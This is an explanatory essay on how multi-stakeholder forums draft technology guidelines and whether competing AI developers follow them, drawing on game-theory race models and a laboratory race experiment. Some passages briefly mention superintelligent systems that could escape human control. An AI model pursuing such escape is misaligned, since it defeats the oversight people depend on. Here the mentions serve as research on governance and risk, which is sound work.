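# How scientists, policymakers and companies write guidelines for a new technology together, and when competing developers follow them

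## What these forums are and why they are convened early

A multi-stakeholder forum brings together scientists, public officials, companies and sometimes others to produce a shared text on how to develop or use a technology. The text can range from a page of principles to a detailed code that a regulator later relies on. A well-known precursor is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and a recent example is the drafting of the European code for general-purpose AI.

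Organisers often convene these forums before a technology has much of a market, hoping that companies will agree more easily while they have little to lose. But the companies are usually rivals. Each developer (a company or laboratory that builds the technology) may gain by moving faster than the others, so taking time to be careful puts it at a disadvantage. This situation, called race dynamics, is the main reason to doubt that a jointly written guideline will change what developers do.

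### Who holds the pen

Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, set a lower minimum for membership. They require two or more classes of actors who jointly govern something they regard as a public matter, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. Their classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, and they chose a minimum of two partly to include as many cases as possible. For a new technology, three groups make a more sensible minimum, because scientists know most about the hazards, companies know the products, and officials can attach consequences to the guidelines.

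The part of their definition about authority matters more than how many groups take part. Where one party commands and the rest obey, Raymond and DeNardis count the rest as governed, not as participants in governance. This gives a test for co-design, in which participants from several groups shape the text itself. In a consultation, a ministry or a company drafts the text, invites comments and decides alone which ones to use. In lobbying, one interested party tries to change a text that officials control, usually without having to answer the other interested parties in the same room. When companies write rules by themselves, the result is self-regulation. Raymond and DeNardis therefore exclude industry associations, which have many centres of decision but only one class of actor.

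In practice, these distinctions are not always clear. A company can lobby a minister in the morning and sit on a drafting group in the afternoon, and many organisers use the label for processes that don't fit it. Raymond and DeNardis found that Internet governance often fell short of its multi-stakeholder rhetoric. One of their examples is a United Nations working group, set up after a 2003 summit, that had to define "Internet governance". Its 40 members came from governments, business and civil society, but most were senior government officials. The bodies that set the Internet's technical standards had no representatives there, and the United States chose not to take part. As might be expected from that membership, the resulting definition gave governments a role in running the Internet.

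*Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* reasonably concludes that a yes-or-no label is too crude and that each process needs rating on several criteria. *Multistakeholderism*, published by CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, makes a harsher criticism. It argues that transnational companies insist on keeping these projects voluntary, which lets them withdraw from any activity they dislike. Co-design does not by itself fix this, because a company that helps write a code can still leave.

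### Responsible innovation

Much of the thinking about how to run such a process comes from the literature on responsible innovation, which means steering research and development by anticipating effects, including those affected, reflecting on aims and changing course in response. The standard account is by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, and it has four dimensions:

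- Anticipation: researchers and funders explore what a technology might do, unintended effects included, without claiming to predict it.
- Inclusion: members of the public and other outsiders join the discussion, preferably early.
- Reflexivity: scientists, funders and regulators examine their own purposes and assumptions.
- Responsiveness: the people in charge can change the shape or direction of the work when values or circumstances change.

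A developer can practise anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion through discussion, at little expense. Responsiveness is harder because it may mean dropping a design or delaying a release, so competition threatens it most. Genus and Stirling (2018) raise a similar concern in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Both the European Union and American nanotechnology programmes adopted responsible innovation as official policy, and Genus and Stirling see a risk that participants end up discussing how to carry out a path that somebody has already chosen. They also cite the criticism that public engagement stays marginal while funders and firms make the key commitments elsewhere and earlier.

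### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the classic argument about timing in a 1980 book. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why these two problems are hard to separate. A technology's effects become evident only as companies build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same steps make it hard to change, so waiting for better knowledge almost inevitably means losing some control.

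Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the state in which a technology has become hard to change. Genus and Stirling recount that he looked at nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle, and found that the least flexible technologies had long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. He named competition, between firms or between states, as a separate obstacle to changing course. Rivals who all expect the same future compete to optimise one design and stop looking at alternatives.

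Suppose a forum proposes six months of outside testing before any release. For a developer with a prototype and no customers, the delay costs some salaries. Three years later, the same delay would cost that developer many times more. It now owns specialised equipment that loses value while idle, and it has told investors when revenue will arrive and promised customers a delivery date. It has hired people for their ability to ship quickly, and its lobbyists have been telling legislators that outside testing is unnecessary, so changing its position would be embarrassing as well as expensive. Its nearest rival is perhaps three months behind and could release first during the delay.

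Some of these mechanisms have support in the economics of innovation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at the AI developer OpenAI at the time, list what the first company to market can gain: scarce hardware, data and research talent, and customers who would find it hard to switch. They expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close, because a small lead is easy to overturn and each company gains more by not cooperating. Lobbying positions are less well studied, but a recent dispute shows how they become fixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability development to what safety work can match. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics warned government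 intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, an objection that is much weaker before there are any incumbents.

The case for starting early has two weaknesses, though. First, Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be an advantage in AI. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, developers have less reason to race, and a forum has less reason to convene before they do. Second, people tend to cite Collingridge for his dilemma and not for his answer to it. Because he doubted early foresight, he wanted people to take small, easily reversed decisions and to keep monitoring and debating the technology long after it had become established. A forum that fixes detailed substantive rules in its first year relies on knowledge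 that he thought nobody had at that stage. Its early rules are probably more reliable on matters that need no forecast, such as who must report accidents, who may inspect, and when the participants will reopen the text.

### The race as a two-player game

A simple model from game theory shows why developers might not follow a guideline. Developers A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves (take the agreed precautions and lose time) or to race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

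| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it. If B holds back with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 1 from racing, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B.

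If a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, A still prefers to race if B races but now prefers to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2). This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both restrain and a bad one in which both race, and which one occurs depends on trust. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from restraint and *p* + 1 from racing, so A restrains whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

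A forum has a different job in each game. In the coordination game, it may be enough for rivals to meet, commit in public and come away believing each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff of 4 for defecting alone has to come down first. Fines or lost customers could lower it, and so could retaliation when the same developers meet repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like a stag hunt for this reason. The payoff also falls if the race might end in a disaster that harms the winner too.

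Askell and colleagues use the general version of this table to derive five factors that favour cooperation. Four are payoffs: a high value for mutual restraint, a small loss from restraining alone, a low gain from exploiting a restrained rival, and a large loss when everyone races. The fifth is trust, represented by *p* above. The factors interact, so a change in the payoffs can reduce the trust required. In the coordination game, if the payoff from restraining alone is 0.5 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance that B will restrain itself is enough to make restraint worthwhile for A.

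People who write about AI disagree about which game-theory model fits its developers, and much of the argument concerns states rather than companies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) is a trust dilemma. A state has reason to race only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and a system that powerful is also the one most likely to provoke a war or escape control. But in their own example, a state still builds if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that its adversary will build one if it holds back, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore does little to predict the result, which depends on what the players believe about the danger and about each other.

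### What a forum can produce

The documents these forums can produce differ in how much a developer loses by ignoring them. Principles such as "systems should be safe" have the least force, because they are compatible with almost any conduct and a breach is hard to show. A code of conduct names actions, such as testing before release and reporting accidents, so an outsider can at least ask whether the company took them. A technical standard also specifies which test to run, on what equipment and with what result, so buyers or insurers can write it into contracts. A code backed by law has the most force, because following it helps a company meet a legal duty, as with the European code for general-purpose AI.

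The order is only approximate. Many Internet standards need no enforcement because a device that ignores them cannot connect to the others, and Raymond and DeNardis remark that coordination problems have been more common in that field than problems of cooperation. Safety standards usually do need enforcement, because a product that skips the safety test still works, at least for a while, and reaches the market sooner. But a more binding text also gives a reluctant developer more reason not to sign.

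### Five conditions and three measures

The table and the dilemma together suggest five conditions under which competing developers should be more likely to follow a guideline. These conditions are hypotheses, and each could be wrong or unimportant.

- Coverage is the share of serious competitors that have accepted the guideline. One capable outsider who keeps racing can leave every signatory with the 0 in the table.
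- Observability is how easily others can see whether a signatory keeps its word. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement, and then its rivals have no bright line to respond to. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.
- Consequence is what a breach costs the signatory: lost funding, a legal penalty, lost customers or retaliation by rivals. It works directly on the 4.
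- Timing is whether the parties agree before investments, market leads and habits have set.
- Shared danger is the degree to which the developers expect to suffer from the harm themselves. It makes racing less attractive whatever the rival does.

Timing and shared danger may well pull against each other. Developers who meet early often have no evidence yet that the technology could hurt them, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma seen from inside a company. Nor does an early start guarantee relaxed competitors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that models states, find the pull towards racing strongest when the players are nearly level, and in a young field they may be. (Two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but this particular result gives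 their side no comfort.)

Testing any of this requires a careful definition of influence. Suppose eight of ten developers sign a code that asks for outside testing, and six of those eight carry out the tests. The signing rate is 80% and the compliance rate among signatories is 75%, and a press release could present either figure as a success. The two signatories that skip the tests are free riding, because they benefit from the code's reputation without doing what it asks. Now suppose five of the six compliant companies were already testing and would have continued without the code. The code's additional effect, meaning what developers do only because of it, is that one more company tests.

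Signatures are public, and an auditor can often check compliance. The code's additional effect is much harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the code. A comparison with companies that did not sign helps, but careful companies may be more likely to sign, which would make the code look more effective than it is. The comparison can also understate the effect if customers come to expect the tests and the two developers that refused to sign start running them too.

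## Models of agreements between competing developers

Simple models like the four below are useful mainly because they let researchers compare a technology's development with and without a code of conduct, which nobody can do with real history. The modellers specify who the players are, what they know and what they earn, then calculate what each player would do if it looked only after itself. The payoff table in the previous section took its numbers as given, whereas these models derive them from things a forum might be able to change, such as the number of rivals, what they know about one another and the penalty for breaking a promise. The results are not evidence about real companies, but they help to identify which assumption an agreement depends on, and most of the disagreement between the modellers is about assumptions.

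### Choosing once how careful to be

Later modellers often start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016), which models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c*, equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ. It then chooses, once, a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. Because they can lower its score by at most 1, capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, and cutting corners mostly decides it when μ is small.

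The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster (whoever causes it) and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. If one team slightly reduces its safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of reduction, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But its AI also becomes riskier in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is 1 or more.

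If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut back on safety to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to be less careful than the leader by Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of the value it loses when the leader wins instead. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would prefer to overtake, so a leader with a small lead can't be very careful without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

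The percentages below are the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge about capabilities. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private. The risk when teams don't know any capabilities,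 including their own, is never higher than with private or public knowledge.

These results assume that each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others' choices. The model doesn't include agreements, though the paper notes that coordination could move the teams away from this equilibrium, and it recommends joint projects, mergers and shared discoveries to reduce enmity. A forum where rivals meet might well reduce their enmity, but they would also learn more about who is ahead.

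### Penalties for everyone, or only for pledge-breakers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an agreement as part of the race between developers. Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster. They divide a small market each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that took risks may then lose everything in a disaster.

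In the model's main setting, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and the prize comes to 100 per round of safe work. If the risk of disaster is 60%, two safe developers get 51 each per round and two unsafe ones get about 31 each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer gets 61 and the safe one gets 0.6. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier payoff table. If the risk is only 20%, two unsafe developers get 62 each, so both do better than the 51 they would get by working safely. If the risk is 90%, an unsafe developer gets only 15 against a safe one, and safe work spreads without any help.

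More generally, if *v* is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, the pair does better working unsafely when the risk is below 1 − 1/*v* (33% here), and developers choose safety without intervention when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*) (78% here). Governance is needed only between these two thresholds. The model's developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy members who are doing better, rather than calculating what to do.

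A penalty slows the offender down, and if a rival imposes it, the rival slows down too. When the penalty applies to all unsafe work, and punishing slows the rival only a little but the offender a lot, unsafe work declines in the middle zone. It also declines in the low-risk zone, where the developers would have gained from speed, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator who knew the risk could avoid over-regulation by not penalizing unsafe work in the low-risk zone, but nobody knows the risk early in a technology's life, a point for which Han and colleagues cite Collingridge.

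Their alternative is a pledge. Before a race, either developer may offer to work safely, and the pledge binds only if both accept. Only a developer that pledged and then cheated faces a penalty. This allows five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge and punish a partner that cheats;
- pledge and keep it, but never spend anything on punishing;
- pledge and cheat;
- refuse to pledge and work unsafely;
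- refuse to pledge and work safely anyway.

At low risk, developers who openly refuse to pledge take over because they are fast and face no penalty, so there is no over-regulation. In the lower part of the middle zone, pledgers who punish take over. At higher risk, developers who work safely without pledging do. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some cheats survive. The pattern is much the same when an institution does the punishing. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a review of related models, Han (2022) likewise reports that prior commitments produce more cooperation than costly punishment without them, as long as arranging a commitment doesn't reduce payoffs too much.

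The result depends mostly on two features of the set-up. Cheating is visible, so the penalty falls on the developer who cheated. Pledgers also work safely only with partners who have pledged, so a developer can't refuse to pledge and then profit from a careful rival. The paper reports in a footnote that safety is similar when pledgers stay safe regardless of whether their partner has pledged. That is hard to reconcile with the payoffs above, because a refuser would then earn 61 in the dilemma where a faithful pledger earns 51, and the appendix captions seem to describe a different variant. The result probably does require pledgers to work safely only with other pledgers.

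The argument against blanket penalties is also weaker than it looks for a dangerous technology. "Over-regulation" here means a loss to the developers, and a disaster in the model costs the risk-taker its winnings but harms no bystanders. If it did harm them, the range of conditions in which speed is collectively better would shrink and might disappear. The developers also find the right strategy by copying whoever did well in many earlier races, which would not help if the first disaster were severe enough to prevent any later races.

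### When the catastrophe drops out of the choice

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first posted December 2025) assumes that a disaster ruins everybody equally, and argues that this shared risk doesn't make developers careful.

Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost *I*. The system is worth *V* and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is not, each player loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

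- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Suppose *V* = 40, *I* = 10, π = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *D* = 200. The leader expects 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the follower expects −40, so both expect a loss, but leading is better by 22. If the catastrophe is five times as bad (*D* = 1,000), the payoffs are −178 and −200, and leading is still better by 22.

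Tan calls the range of *V* in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With *D* = 200, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Below 12.5 no player wants to lead, and above 62.5 deployment is worth its risk to the leader even without a rival. A worse catastrophe (a higher *D*) raises only the upper limit, so it widens the region.

The algebra is right, but the result depends on the model's definition of waiting, in which the follower waits while its rival deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. Neither player compares leading with an outcome in which nobody deploys. In the example, that outcome is worth 0 to each player, which is better than −18, and once it is available, the size of *D* matters again. The model includes safety research that improves with time, but because the players compare leading and following at the same date, the time gained by waiting also cancels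 out.

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival and the prospect of a more destructive war does deter a first strike. Tan also discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's conclusion that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. That may be a good assumption late in a race, but it means that shared danger, one of the five conditions, restrains a developer only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely.

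Shared danger can even increase the incentive to race. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's expects to gain *D* times the difference in their chances of success by deploying first. In the example, if it puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, this adds 20 to the expected gain from racing, or 100 if the catastrophe is five times as bad. Tan calls this extra gain the "saviour premium".

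Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is collateral that a developer posts in advance and loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to be 2*D* to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two players jointly. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller amounts still help. The second is a binding promise to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower 44% makes the leader wait just as long as collateral of 2*D* would.

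### Pacing when each firm can respond

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after Amodei's call for pacing, and asked whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. "Pacing" means advancing at speed *g*.

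An example with a constant hazard needs five symbols, with time in years:

- *h* is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while capability is ahead of safety. At *h* = 0.1 it takes ten years on average.
- *g* is the speed of safety research. At *g* = 0.5 it is half the speed of a racing firm.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit.
- β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit. Only the difference α − β matters when the firms advance together, and here it is 0.4.
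- *r* is the discount rate, which expresses how much less a firm values later profits. It is 0.5 here, which is very impatient.

If two equal firms start level with safety and both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.2 a year, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/0.3, or 3.33 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow at 0.4 a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − (α − β)) = 1/(0.1 + *h*) times its current annual profit, which is 5 at *h* = 0.1 and 2.5 at *h* = 0.3. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.2 to the growth rate and *h* to the discount rate, so each firm is worth at least as much when both pace as when both race if *h* is 0.2 or more.

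In the low-hazard case, racing firms are certain to meet disaster eventually, after ten years on average. They still prefer to race because they are impatient and the disaster costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted society's losses.

The calculation compares only the joint payoffs when both firms pace and when both race. Whether one firm would keep pacing when it could speed up is a separate question, for which the paper has two cut-offs. The lower one is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is again 0.2. A firm that races alone faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, so it can always secure the joint-racing payoff. If that payoff exceeds the payoff from pacing, no threat can keep the firm pacing permanently.

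The upper cut-off is (1 − *g*)α, so calculating it requires knowing α, not just the difference between α and β. If α = 1 and β = 0.6, it is 0.5. The cut-off comes from the choice facing a firm that is slightly ahead, level with safety, and has a rival that will race whatever happens. By pacing for a while, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its own profit and avoids *h*. When *h* is larger, even this leader prefers to slow down for a time, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

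With these numbers, only racing is an equilibrium below a hazard of 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5 both racing and pacing are, and above 0.5 only pacing is. (The paper also covers hazards that grow as capability pulls away from safety, by converting them into an equivalent constant one.)

A forum could matter most in the middle range of hazard, where each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race, although both would be better off pacing. A forum might move them from racing to pacing by letting them announce what they will do. This is an inference, because the model includes no forum or announcements and doesn't explain where expectations come from. It is plausible because pacing needs no outside enforcement once both firms expect it. At low hazard, though, there would be no good equilibrium for a forum to help firms reach, and at high hazard a forum might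 have little left to do.

Firms that start late can also lose the better equilibrium. Suppose *h* = 0.3 and both firms have already gone beyond what safety research can handle. They would have to pause until safety research caught up, and the hazard would continue during the pause. By the formulas above, pausing is better than racing only if the pause would last less than about 0.64 years, or nearly eight months. If it would last longer, both firms prefer to keep racing, even though each would have gained from pacing had they started in time. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but it makes the timing condition precise, and the result doesn't depend on habits or lobbying.

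### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

In the version with hidden work, a new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only when the firm deploys it after a lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival reacts. The rival then races too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead. In the example with *h* = 0.3, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is at most about 14 months. With *h* = 0.22, just above the lower cut-off, the limit is under three months. Pacing can be sustained with any lag if *h* is above the upper cut-off, and can't be sustained at all if *h* is below the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a case for outside evaluators working within companies, and name METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

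This result is mostly compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose 2013 model teams are safest when they know nothing. The information in the two models is about different things and arrives at different times. In the 2013 model, a team learns how *capable* its rivals are and then makes its only decision. Learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut safety, and the race ends before anyone can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm keeps learning what its rival is *doing* and can respond each time. A firm has less reason to speed up because it knows its rival would see this and race in return.

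*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, varies how quickly two racing firms learn that the other has stopped and how far they trust each other. Either firm may stop for good at any time, and its rival finds out after a random delay. With instant news, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. There is also an equilibrium, when news is slow enough, in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh remark that observability doesn't arise in the static race of Armstrong and his co-authors, which is true at least of observing conduct.

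More transparency does not always help in this model, however. To study trust, the model includes each firm's suspicion that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster news can then make matters worse at first, because a firm that will soon hear of its rival's stop has reason to wait for proof before stopping itself. Early stopping returns only when news becomes faster still.

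Tan describes another exception in an informal discussion alongside the model. A leader can take its time over safety if inspection shows that its rival is years from deployment, but a trailing developer that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system, because nothing later could make up for losing. The trailing developer then faces the one-shot choice of the 2013 model, at the end of a longer race.

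The safest information for a forum to share is probably about developers' conduct, such as which tests a developer ran or whether it has begun a training run it promised to delay, shared while there is still time to respond. Sharing a ranking of who is closest to winning is riskier. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a report on a large training run also reveals the developer's progress.

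### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

People who don't know what position they will later hold tend to favour rules that are fair to every position, because they may end up in any of them. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty" in an argument about constitutions, and the political scientist Oran Young applied it to international agreements. The uncertainty is supposed to be real, whereas John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment.

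Suppose that under a safety rule, whichever of two developers takes the lead will lose 4 units and the other will gain 6. Once the leader is known, it will refuse to sign. Before then, each developer has an even chance of leading, so each expects to gain 1 unit on average and signs. This is a better reason to convene early than the hope that people will be more relaxed. However, the leader will still lose 4 units by obeying the rule, so it will have a reason to break the agreement.

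In the 2013 model, risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about who is ahead. This seems to support the argument, but the model assumes that the teams still know nothing when they choose how careful to be. Developers who sign a code in ignorance will make most of their safety decisions years later, when they know a good deal about who is ahead. With two teams at full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is then 33% or 42%, and they can't achieve the 0% of the no-information case unless something holds them to the code.

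Roussel and colleagues' model of states separates two kinds of uncertainty that the veil argument treats as one. When states don't know who will lead, they are often nearly level, which favours racing. When they don't know whether anyone can build the technology at all, a sprint may win nothing, so a pause makes sense under a wider range of conditions. A young field usually has both kinds of uncertainty, and the model doesn't show which has the stronger effect. Under some conditions in the model, the leading state prefers to pause while the one behind races to overtake it. The likely defector is then the state behind, whereas the veil argument is concerned with defection by the leader.

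The argument for early agreement is strongest for Tan's prize-sharing clause, which promises the loser 44% of the winnings. The clause costs nothing on average when two players have equal chances, but it costs a player that already expects to win nearly half the prize. If developers are ever going to accept such a clause, they will accept it early. It would also keep working after they learned who was likely to win, provided that courts enforced it, because it reduces what a developer gains by being first.

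In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an early agreement would restrain little at first, because the firms race even in the pacing equilibrium while capability is below what safety research can handle and racing is harmless. When one firm is ahead and ready to pace, it has to let its rival catch up. In the model, it waits because it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and it can expect that only if it will be able to see what the rival does. A promise to wait plays no part in that decision, though a firm would surely make one more readily before it knew it would be the one ahead.

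## Laboratory experiments on races, pledges and penalties

The developers in these models either calculate their best move or copy whoever did best, but real people may do neither. Experimenters can test this by paying people to play similar games and changing one rule at a time. If they assign players to the rules at random, a large difference in behaviour probably comes from the rule.

### A race between two strangers

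*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns one of Han's earlier race models into a two-player game. Each player represents a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps. They then see each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race takes nine rounds on average and the players don't know when it will end. The game has no forum where players can make pledges, and no penalties for breaking them.

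If both players choose Safe in a round, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

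These rules make it very tempting to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, the one who chose Unsafe wins the whole prize, with an expected payoff of about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60% and about 99 if it is 90%. The higher risk matters far more when both players always choose Unsafe. They expect about 27 points each at 60% and 7 at 90%.

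Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions exclude the first round and use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2.

### The planned tests found nothing

Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their two main hypotheses, meaning that they published them before collecting data. This prevents researchers from presenting a pattern they found in the results as their prediction. The data didn't support either hypothesis.

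The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. The experiment was too small to detect a very small effect, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference is unlikely to be much more than six percentage points in either direction. The paper's evolutionary model predicts a far larger difference at its reference settings. Its most successful strategy is to start Unsafe at 60% risk and Safe at 90%, then copy the rival in both cases, so a population that followed the model would switch from nearly always Unsafe to nearly always Safe. The model resembles the data only if its players behave much more randomly than they do at those settings.

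The other prediction was that people who like risk would choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between a very small sum and a large one. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10%. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two versions. However, they played months later and were a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of them, compared with 23% in the version with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the regressions control for nationality and other characteristics, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the level of risk affected participants' choices.

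### What seemed to matter instead

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which take up most of the paper. The clearest is that players tended to respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own. If a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Chance alone would rarely produce a pattern this strong (p = 0.002), and it fits many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy their opponent's last move.

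But the size of this effect depends on the statistical method. The paper's appendix reports a regression, planned as a test of risk preferences, that allows for some pairs being more inclined to race than others. In that regression, the rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. The higher estimate may well be too high, but this result doesn't settle the matter, because such regressions can themselves distort the effect of earlier moves.

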